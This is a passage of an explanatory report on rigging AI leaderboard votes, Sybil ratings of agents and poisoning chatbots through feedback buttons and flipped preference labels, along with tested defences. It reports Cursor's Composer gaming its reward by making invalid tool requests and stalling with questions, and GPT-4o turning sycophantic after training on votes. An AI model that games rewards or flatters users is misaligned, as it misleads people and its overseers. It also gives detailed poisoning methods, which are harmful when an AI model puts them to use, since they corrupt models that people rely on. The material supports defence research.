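| Move in the ranking | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

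The attack needs few votes because it has to outweigh only the honest votes on one model, not all 1.7 million. The model in fifth place had 47,703 votes, and the attack that moved it to first place added nearly 7%. The model in last place had only 2,443, and the 381 rigged votes added about 16%. A new model with few votes would be even easier to move. The attack is laborious because models are selected at random, so the attacker has to submit about 65 prompts for each useful vote.

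Better recognition of a target model's answers lowers that burden, but only up to a point. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a language model to recognise a target's answers, using imitations of the target as hard training examples. On prompts from LMArena, it picked the target's answer over another model's in 91% of tests for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then tested how much it would help an attacker in simulations based on 140,000 released votes.

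An attacker who recognised answers only by their length in characters needed 109,100 interactions to take a model from 45th place to first. An attacker with an ordinary neural classifier needed 70,600, and one with InterPol needed 64,700. Cho and Kim report that InterPol needed 19% fewer interactions on average, but that average includes comparisons with length-based methods. Compared with the neural classifier, InterPol needed 1% to 13% fewer, depending on the target and the goal. Once an attacker can recognise most answers, recognising them more accurately seems to help little.

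The choice of votes mattered more. In the same study, an attacker who also voted against the three top-ranked models needed about 70% fewer interactions on average than one who voted only for the target. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to second took 2,000 interactions instead of 16,800. Moving it to first took 22,200 instead of 45,800, although the attacker cast nearly twice as many votes (3,066 instead of 1,618). Voting against rivals lets the attacker use many battles where the target is absent, much as in Min and colleagues' attack.

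Image generators may be even easier to recognise. A site could try to keep them anonymous by supplying the prompts itself, so that visitors cannot choose revealing ones. Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) tested this defence in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, using 280 prompts from an image leaderboard and 19 generators. They compared each image with new ones that the candidate generators made from the same prompt, and identified the right generator about 87% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. The attacker needs access to the candidate generators, and accuracy fell to 57% with only one comparison image from each.

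### Attacks through prompts and new entries

An attacker may not need to recognise every model, or any at all. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on more than 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. The attacker could add up to 10,000 votes, about 10% of the total.

In one of Fleisig and colleagues' voting attacks, the attacker votes for the target if it appears and otherwise for the worse model. The attacker needs to recognise only the target and makes no calculations. They compared this with a version of Min and colleagues' attack, in which the attacker recognises every model and recalculates the scores for each vote.

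| | Simple rule | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 15 places | 20 places |
| Models that gained more than 10 places | 21 | 23 |
| Models that reached the top five | 15 | 8 |

The attacker had the same access and maximum budget in both cases, so comparing them isolates the effect of detailed knowledge fairly well. Detailed knowledge produced the largest single gain, but the simple rule worked better for models near the top. The rule probably works because votes for the worse model narrow the gaps between the target's rivals, so the target's rigged wins move it past more of them.

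In a second attack, the attacker finds a kind of prompt on which the target model does well, submits many prompts of that kind, and votes honestly. In the simulation, prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and prompts in Croatian moved another from 38th to 23rd. Some models moved after as few as 500 extra prompts. Because every vote is honest, a search for dishonest votes would not detect the attack.

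These gains may be overestimates, because Fleisig and colleagues simulated new prompts by copying existing battles. A language needed only 20 battles to be included, so 10,000 extra battles could include each original about 500 times. If a model had done well in those 20 by luck, the copies would raise its ranking as if it were more skilled. However, the attack also produced gains of up to 14 places when the researchers grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics, and those groups probably contain many more battles.

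In the third attack, people who can submit models add copies of one that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals, which adds to the target's wins and its rivals' losses. Adding up to ten copies raised one model from 19th place to fourth, although most gains were between one and seven places. Combining new entries with selected prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places.

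New entries can also reorder a leaderboard without bad intent. In the same data, including or excluding a family of models moved some unrelated models by up to four places. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the set of 57,477 votes, 28 models changed position and one moved ten places.

Fleisig and colleagues caution that their dataset is much smaller than that of LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes. They found that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Gains of two or three places took under 2,000 votes in their data, which suggests up to 100,000 on the text leaderboard. The largest gains took 10,000 votes and would take 500,000 there. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, remain about as easy to manipulate as the simulations suggest.

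On a leaderboard, an attacker's share of the votes matters more than the number of votes they cast, because extra honest votes involve the same models whose rankings the attacker wants to change.

### The platform's countermeasures

LMArena already had some protections when Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the weakness to it in August 2024. It used a commercial service to block bots, limited how often each visitor could vote, looked for malicious users, and discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. By January 2025 it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated programs.

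These defences can make rigging expensive, but none makes it impossible. Huang, Nasr and colleagues divide the attacker's cost into the classifier, the accounts and the individual actions. Without defences, the $440 classifier is almost the whole cost. If the site allowed 100 interactions per account, the 206,000 interactions that took a model from fifth place to first would require 2,060 accounts.

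They also suggest rejecting prompts that someone has used before, or giving them less weight. Each of their classifiers works on only one prompt, so the attacker would have to train a new one each time, at about $2.20. The 45,000 interactions that took a model from second place to first would then cost about $99,000. But this defence may be much weaker in practice, because Min and colleagues' classifier recognised models on new prompts, without retraining, well enough to raise the targets' ranks. A developer promoting its own model has an even easier task, since it knows far more about how that model writes.

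Another defence compares each user's votes with those of ordinary visitors. In Huang, Nasr and colleagues' simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but missed those who voted for the model with the higher public ranking, as most honest visitors would.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore tried publishing slightly inaccurate scores. Attackers who relied on these scores copied the errors and became easier to detect. Adding more noise caught more attackers, but it also showed readers more models in the wrong order, undermining the leaderboard's main purpose.

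Min and colleagues tested three defences against their own attacks, and Fleisig and colleagues tested a change to the scoring formula.

| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend anyone who casts the same vote 100 times in a row | Voting only for the target and otherwise abstaining | Removes 80% of the gain |
| Flag users whose votes differ from the normal pattern | Voting in every battle, past votes known | Works at first, but detection drops to 20% if the attacker casts about 20% of votes normally |
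| Flag users whose votes differ from the normal pattern | Voting in every battle, public scores only | Rarely detects the attacker |
| Discard votes against a model with over a 70% chance of winning | Voting in every battle | Leaves a gain of 6 or 7 places |
| Give more weight to wins by strong models | Adding copies of a model | Cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 |

The attacker who mixed in normal votes gave up less than 15% of the gain. The attack that needs less information was also harder to detect, so knowing the past votes could even be a disadvantage.

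Discarding unlikely votes harms honest visitors too. If a model wins 75% of its battles with another, the filter would throw out a quarter of the honest votes between them and make the stronger model look unbeatable. The new scoring formula halved the largest gain from adding copies, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

LMArena also publishes a ranking that corrects for answer length. Rigging worked there too, with an average gain of four places. Vicuna-7B rose by up to 13 places, compared with nine on the ordinary leaderboard.

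All of these tests used past votes, so they do not show how well logins, CAPTCHAs and limits on voting work on the live site. Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that no defence would stop someone who can hire enough people to cast plausible votes.

### Observed manipulation of agent ratings

Chatbot Arena's developers said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because an attacker who mostly votes like an ordinary visitor is hard to notice.

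The evidence of manipulation is much stronger for a newer rating system, ERC-8004. It is a set of rules for recording the identities and reputations of AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks and make payments by themselves, on public blockchains, which anyone can read. Customers rate the agents they have used, and others can consult those ratings before hiring one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the system on three blockchains from its launch in early 2026 until 13 May. By then it contained more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings.

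They collected every registration and rating, along with the linked files, transaction fees and records of payments to agents. They then flagged reviewers whose accounts showed signs of coordination and so could be Sybils, multiple accounts controlled by one person.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose reputation they affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
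| Rated agents left with no valid ratings after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Blockchain accounts do not show who owns them, so each flag is an inference from the public record. Some flagged reviewers may be honest, and a careful attacker may have avoided being flagged. But even if a fair number of the flags were wrong, most agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base would have few trustworthy ratings left. On Ethereum, a large majority of reviewers were flagged, but they affected only about a quarter of the rated agents, so they seem to have concentrated on relatively few.

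The manipulation required very little knowledge. The rules forbid owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate from there. Reviewers do not have to prove that they used the agent, and Xiong and colleagues found that few ratings included such proof. A single extreme rating can also shift an agent's overall score. At the median prices in the table, a thousand false ratings would cost about $55 on Ethereum, $4.20 on BNB Smart Chain and $2.70 on Base.

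Many of the registered agents may not be real services. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working connection. The false ratings may therefore have misled few customers. Xiong and colleagues studied the ratings as a guide to choosing an agent and did not examine whether anyone had used them to train a model.

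## Feedback buttons in deployed chatbots: what companies and users report

OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and in April 2025 those votes helped change how the chatbot behaved towards hundreds of millions of people. Votes on a leaderboard or an agent registry, by contrast, may never enter a model's training data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, although nobody had attacked the system. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

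OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The votes probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

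Adding a reward based on thumbs ratings can change which answer scores higher, depending on the weight it gets. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs reward has a quarter of the main reward's weight, the honest answer still scores 0.25 points higher overall, but at half the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher.

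Unlike OpenAI, Meta published the reward weights for its experiment with heart reactions. Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied only the weight for hearts. With hearts weighted at 0.1, users gave 9.7% more hearts than they gave the baseline model, about a third of the increase at 0.3. The model's helpfulness score also fell further at 0.3.

Several of OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The new model generally did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That user trial was a poor independent check because it relied partly on thumbs votes, the same kind of data that had helped to cause the problem.

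By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to invite some users to try models early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

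The episode is good evidence that button data can help change a product with 500 million weekly users. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the votes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no test of the votes alone. It also doesn't show that a small group could steer the model, because the votes came from many ordinary users whose preferences leaned the same way.

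### What developers disclose in 2026

The main developers say they may train on feedback, but they explain little about how. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers personal and business accounts. Anthropic has two pages titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one for personal accounts and one for businesses using its commercial products. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with it cover the Gemini chatbot.

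| Service | Conversations without a vote | Conversations with a vote | How long the company keeps feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | May train models unless the user opts out | The whole conversation may train models, even after an opt-out | Not stated |
| ChatGPT for businesses and OpenAI's API | Excluded unless the organisation opts in | API customers can opt in by giving feedback in a testing tool | Not stated |
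| Claude, personal accounts | May train models if the user allows it, or after a safety review | The whole conversation may train models | Up to 5 years |
| Claude for businesses and Anthropic's API | Excluded by default | The whole conversation may train models; on team plans, owners can turn the buttons off | Up to 5 years |
| Gemini apps | May train models if the user keeps activity history on | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with history off | Up to 3 years after review |

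These settings protect users' privacy and do little to stop an attacker, who can simply open a personal account and leave training on.

Some services also collect the side-by-side comparisons that DPO requires. According to *Feedback*, Google's policy for its developer tool AI Studio, users sometimes see two responses to their prompt and choose one. Google records the choice and all the options, and uses such feedback to develop its models. ChatGPT was showing some users pairs of responses by May 2024. A malicious user could therefore supply complete preference pairs, although the model would still write both responses.

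The companies describe some processing before training. OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in the data. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. Google has specially trained teams review feedback and stores reviewed feedback separately from the user's account.

None of these policies mentions screening for malicious votes. The companies may do it without saying so, since they wrote the pages to explain privacy and a detailed account could help attackers. However, screening could be harder once the user's ID is removed. If one account casts 500 suspicious votes, a company can easily link them by ID, but without the ID it has to rely on similarities between the conversations. The policies don't specify whether any screening happens before the ID is removed.

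Meta is more open about what it tried. Han and colleagues noticed that users rarely gave hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so a model trained on hearts would learn not to refuse often enough. Using a simple safety classifier to remove the conversations responsible barely helped.

Based on what the companies disclose in 2026, outsiders have only minimal knowledge of how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn from feedback. They know that their votes may be used, but not whether the company trains on them directly or through a reward model, how much weight the votes get, or what share of them the company discards. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update gives recipe knowledge of that update, and Meta's paper gives it for a 2025 experiment, but either company may have changed its methods since. Outsiders can't read other users' votes, so they would need a leak or an insider to get data knowledge.

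An attack is still possible when the attacker lacks information, since the laboratory attacks that used votes needed only minimal knowledge. But it is hard to plan, because the attacker can't work out how many votes to cast.

### Products that retrain within hours

The maker of the programming editor Cursor has published more about how it trains its Tab model, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company trains the model on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

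In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show it only if users accept it at least 25% of the time.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the share of decisions attackers would need to make. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain suggestion 20% of the time, and attackers accept it whenever they see it. If attackers make a share f of the decisions, the overall acceptance rate is 0.2 + 0.8f, which reaches 25% when f is 6.25%. For a worse suggestion that honest users accept only 5% of the time, f must be about 21%. As under PPO, attackers also depend on the model making the suggestion. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, so these percentages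 are only illustrative.

An attacker would need a lot of work to supply even a small share of all decisions. Two hours of traffic is about 33 million requests. If a tenth of them produced a visible suggestion, the attacker would have to make about 33,000 decisions to supply 1% of the total, and later honest decisions could undo the effect.

Cursor uses a slower version of this process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company turns users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. In a live trial, the trained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

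Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the rules for turning reactions into rewards. Cursor initially threw out examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a software tool, so the model learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid a negative reward. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. No user caused either problem, but both show that a small detail of data processing that outsiders can't see can change what a model learns from feedback.

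Frequent releases give an attacker more chances to see what the model has learned and adjust the attack. A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for the hands-on testing that gave OpenAI its only warning about GPT-4o. But a company that releases several versions a day can quickly replace a bad one.

### False reports against deployed filters

The clearest precedent for attacks through feedback comes from email. Gmail users can mark a message as "not spam", and Google uses such reports to train its spam filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account from inside Google, describes spammers who reported huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein does not say whether any succeeded.

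These spammers needed to know little more than that reports affected the filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already shown in the laboratory that such attacks could work. In 2008, they made SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

Spammers have two advantages over a malicious chatbot user. They write the messages and also vote on them, so they have the same access as someone who adds complete rows to a dataset. They can also check the result quickly by sending a message to their own account and seeing whether it reaches the inbox, whereas a chatbot user may wait months for a new version of the chatbot.

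Attackers also use feedback to harm others. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein advises companies to assume that people will misuse any feedback mechanism and to limit how much of the training data a small group of users can supply.

### Who votes, and how much an organised group counts

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated response with the original, and 29% had written comments. Of those who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Daily users were somewhat more likely to have used the buttons.

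These figures greatly overstate how often people vote in general. Cooper and Zafiroglu were studying people who give feedback, so they advertised on forums for AI enthusiasts and screened paid participants by asking whether they had submitted any. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 21% worked or had worked in AI or a related field. In Meta's data, only about one message in a thousand received a heart. The two results are compatible because one counts people who have ever voted and the other counts messages. They also concern different buttons. OpenAI has not published a comparable rate for ChatGPT.

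When few honest users vote, an organised group counts for far more than its share of the traffic. Suppose attackers receive a share a of all responses and vote on every one, while other users vote on a share v of theirs. The attackers' share of the votes is then

a / (a + (1 − a)v).

Attackers with 0.1% of the traffic cast half of all votes if v is 0.1%, but would cast only 1% if v were 10%.

Attackers would need many votes to supply even a small share of the feedback on a large service. If 500 million users each receive 20 responses a week, and 0.1% of those 10 billion responses get an honest vote, there are about 10 million honest votes a week. Attackers would have to cast about a million votes a week to supply 9% of the total. But a subject that comes up in 100,000 responses a week would attract only about 100 honest votes, which attackers could match with 100 of their own.

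Honest votes also cluster by subject. Han and colleagues found that hearts were most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave one to end a chat warmly. Technical or legal subjects probably receive fewer. But Meta treated each response without a heart as a negative example, so attackers targeting a subject with few hearts would still face many negative examples, even if no one actively opposed them.

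An organised minority can also influence a company without using feedback buttons. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users campaigned for its return under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to Lai (2026), who analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign, OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also took account of users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The campaign was not poisoning, because these users openly asked for what they wanted. But if they had expressed the same preference by voting together, a system designed to detect coordinated votes might have treated them as attackers.

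### Why developers keep collecting feedback

Companies could avoid malicious votes by relying on AI judges, but they would lose information from users. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how well models correct faulty answers with and without a user's comments. They planted errors in 2,000 answers to difficult questions and used 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained.

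| Model and data | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

A thumbs-down carries much less information than the feedback in these tests, which explained the problem in words. Feedback that only marked the answer as wrong raised the correction rate for planted errors by about 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and about 10 for Qwen3-8B.

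Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model used as a judge, often failed to pick the better answer. In the real conversations where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem only with feedback, the judge preferred the corrected answer 34% of the time. It tended to favour changes in style over corrections to the content. A company that used such a judge to filter votes might therefore discard some of its most valuable feedback.

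The results for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. An AI judge decided whether each new answer had dealt with the user's complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. An answer that followed a mistaken or malicious complaint would also have counted as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to apply to training, but they tested only the correction of individual answers.

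Even honest reactions can damage a model that learns from them repeatedly. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small Qwen3 models every night on the tasks they seemed to have done well that day. In an online-shopping simulation, training on attempts that had actually succeeded raised the average score from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. Kongsilp then replaced the true results with a second model's judgments of success, based on simulated users' reactions.

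An early version of this second model misclassified polite thanks as approval. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, when each had trained on one to three failed attempts for which the user had thanked the assistant. With a stricter version, four of five runs stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks. Their scores then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60 for reasons Kongsilp does not know, although few of the attempts they trained on were failures.

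In a customer-service simulation, users could not see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the attempts chosen for training were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and some trained on only a handful of examples in a night, so these collapses don't mean that three false votes could ruin a large chatbot. The customer-service result probably applies more widely. Honest votes protect a model from false ones only when honest users can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a chatbot gives a confident but false answer about tax law, many honest users may approve of it along with the attacker.

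### Whether anyone has poisoned a chatbot this way

None of these accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Cursor includes a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a chatbot through preference data. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because the companies wrote most of the accounts to explain privacy or training methods.

An outsider probably could not confirm a case of poisoning alone, because a chatbot's false claim could come from malicious votes, the model's original training data, or a web page the chatbot had just read. The company, which alone has the votes, could look for groups of accounts that had approved the same claim in response to similar prompts. It could then train a copy of the model without those votes and check whether the claim disappeared. This would be expensive for a large model, and for a product like Composer the company would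 first have to work out which of many versions had learned the behaviour.

The company would also need to have kept the right records. Anthropic's five-year and Google's three-year retention limits give investigators plenty of time, but votes without user IDs are harder to trace to a group. A broad change in the model's behavior would be easier to notice, and OpenAI reversed one within days, but a backdoor might stay hidden until someone used the trigger. The first evidence could instead come from the attackers' own communications, such as the black-market post in Bursztein's account about how to use Google against a competitor.

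## Tests of defences, and whether secrecy about training helps

Because a chatbot's behaviour is hard to trace back to malicious votes, developers have good reason to stop poisoned data before or during training. They can remove suspicious examples, change the training objective, use separate data for each training stage, or check the contributors. Comparison sites already rely on login checks and vote limits, which make an attack harder but do nothing about false votes that get through.

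### Removing suspicious examples

Wu and colleagues tested their label-flipping attacks against defences that other researchers designed for ordinary classifiers. Spectral outlier removal drops pairs whose internal representations differ markedly from the rest. High-loss removal trains a first reward model, drops the pairs it fits worst, and trains a second model on what remains. Wu's team set it to drop 1.5 times as many pairs as the attacker had poisoned, but a real developer would not know how many were poisoned. A third method, ALIBI, keeps every pair. It adds random noise to the labels, a technique from differential privacy that limits the influence of any single record. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the original labels.

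| Setting | Spectral removal | High-loss removal | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped on Hopper and Walker2D, but not on Reacher |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Limited help | Limited help, but the most consistent |
| Product reviews, 10% flipped | Little effect | Little effect | Cut success from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |
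| Language-model data, 0.3% flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The failure on the language-model data probably comes from that dataset's many repeated responses. If the attacker reverses most of the labels on one response, the reward model learns the false labels and fits the few remaining honest ones badly. High-loss removal may then discard the honest labels. ALIBI limits the effect of any single label, but here dozens of false labels pushed the model in the same direction.

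Wang and colleagues tried a similar filter against RankPoison, their attack that lengthens a model's answers. They dropped the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss. The attack had raised the average answer from 63.1 tokens to 85.6, and the filter reduced it to 76.8, removing about 40% of the added length. But the share of harmful answers, which the attack had raised from 7.4% to 9.9%, rose further to 12.0% after filtering.

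RankPoison is hard to catch by filtering out high-loss pairs because it flips pairs whose two responses a clean reward model scores almost equally, so the flips barely raise that model's loss. Many of the highest-loss pairs are probably honestly labelled but difficult, and some may teach the model a lot about safety. Wang and colleagues did not apply the filter to clean data, so it is unclear how much harm it would do when there is no attack.

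Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that detection does not work against their poisoned pairs either, because the added answers closely resemble honest ones in wording and meaning. They measured this resemblance but did not run a filter. Thousands of the new pairs also mentioned the same company or group, which a developer might notice by comparing how often names appeared in two versions of a public file.

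### Using a reward model's internal features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look for bad labels inside the reward model. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on about 102,000 pairs concerning safety, and train a sparse autoencoder to separate its internal activity into 16,384 features.
2. For each feature, add up its activity over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculate (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C). The constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme values.
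3. Ask GPT-4o to rate how relevant the features with the largest values are to safety, and keep those with the top rating. This left 32 features.
4. Score each pair by how much more strongly its chosen response activates the safe features, and how much less strongly the unsafe ones, than its rejected response does. Discard the pairs with the lowest scores.

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of a pair's score, so a falsely labelled pair with one plainly dangerous answer should fall near the bottom of the list. If both answers are equally safe, the score stays near zero after the swap, so this method would probably miss most of RankPoison's flips.

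Discarding 4% of the pairs raised accuracy on a public safety test from 92.3% to 94.2% for a reward model with 1 billion parameters, and from 94.9% to 96.5% for one with 3 billion. Discarding random pairs never took the smaller model above 93.0% or the larger one above 94.7%, so the gains are probably real. Discarding more than 4% helped less.

Shi and colleagues used the method to clean up the datasets' ordinary labels, but did not test it on planted poison. A serious attack could also change which features the reward model learns, and the 32 features would be of little use against poisoned data that advertises a soft drink.

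An attacker can use the same scores to choose which labels to flip. Shi and colleagues flipped the labels on the highest-scoring pairs, and compared this with flipping labels on random pairs and on the pairs whose two responses a clean reward model scored furthest apart. The table gives results for the smaller model, whose accuracy without poisoning was 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on ordinary chat.

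| How the attacker chooses pairs | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2% | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By the gap between reward scores | 89.9% | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By safety features | 83.1% | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The number of flips is the same in each column, so the differences between columns show how much the attacker gains from better information. About 510 random flips did not measurably lower the model's safety score, while 510 flips chosen by features lowered it by nine percentage points. The feature-based attack was also harder to notice because the model's accuracy on chat stayed high.

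### Changing the training objective

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) base the defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* on the result behind their attack. For a log-linear policy, flipping a label shifts the gradient by βd, where d is the difference between the two responses' features. The size of this shift, s = β‖d‖, does not depend on which response the label favours, so an attacker cannot change it by flipping labels and a developer can calculate it even from poisoned data.

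In their Trim-K method, the developer chooses a number K that should be at least as large as the number of false labels, discards the K pairs with the largest s, and minimises the usual DPO loss averaged over the remaining N − K pairs. The developer does not try to identify which labels are false. A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every pair but gives the pair ranked r among the top K a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). It approaches Trim-K as τ shrinks and ordinary DPO as τ grows.

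Yang and colleagues prove that, after trimming, no set of K flips can move the gradient away from that of the full honest dataset by more than

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K),

where S is the sum of the K discarded values of s and δ is the largest value left. The first term limits the error from discarding honest information, and the second limits the effect of the flips that remain. Dividing the total by the curvature of the loss gives the greatest possible distance between the trained parameters and the honest ones, provided that training stays within a bounded region.

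Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, K is 500, the discarded values average 0.18 and δ is 0.15. The remaining flips can shift the gradient by at most 0.0079, and discarding pairs can shift it by up to 0.0165. Under ordinary DPO, 500 flips can shift it by at most S/N, or 0.009. The formula's limit is always larger than S/N, so the theorem caps the damage but doesn't prove that trimming is better than not trimming. The actual shift from discarding pairs may be far below its limit, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not rank methods.

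The test of the defence used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and a severe attack that flipped 30% of the labels (48,000). The table shows the KL divergence between each policy and one trained with ordinary DPO on honest data, calculated over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means that the two policies are identical. The "penalty" is the λ term that discourages movement away from the reference parameters.

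| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Pairs with the largest s flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
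| WDPO, designed for shifts in the preference data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it discards. The targeted attack used the greedy algorithm from Yang and colleagues' earlier work, which chooses flips by their direction, and only 42% of its flips were among the discarded pairs. Trimming therefore removed nearly 28,000 honest labels and lowered the share of false ones only from 30% to 25%. The resulting policy was further from the honest one than with no defence. The penalty produced most of the improvement against this attack, cutting the distance from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding trimming cut it to 0.118, but the older method WDPO did better than the penalty with or without trimming.

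The correction for random errors was the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack. It assumes that a known share ε of labels are wrong by chance, and it multiplies the gradient shift from each flip by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 when ε is 0.3. Random flips shift the gradient in many directions and largely cancel out, but a targeted attacker picks flips that shift it the same way. A developer who prepares only for careless raters could therefore make a deliberate attack much worse.

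These defences also distort the policy when the data are clean. With K still set to 48,000, Trim-K moved the policy by 0.018, nearly half as far as 48,000 random flips did under ordinary DPO. Soft-Trim-K moved it by 0.007. Both methods are the same as ordinary DPO if the developer sets K to zero, but the developer wouldn't know in advance that the data were clean.

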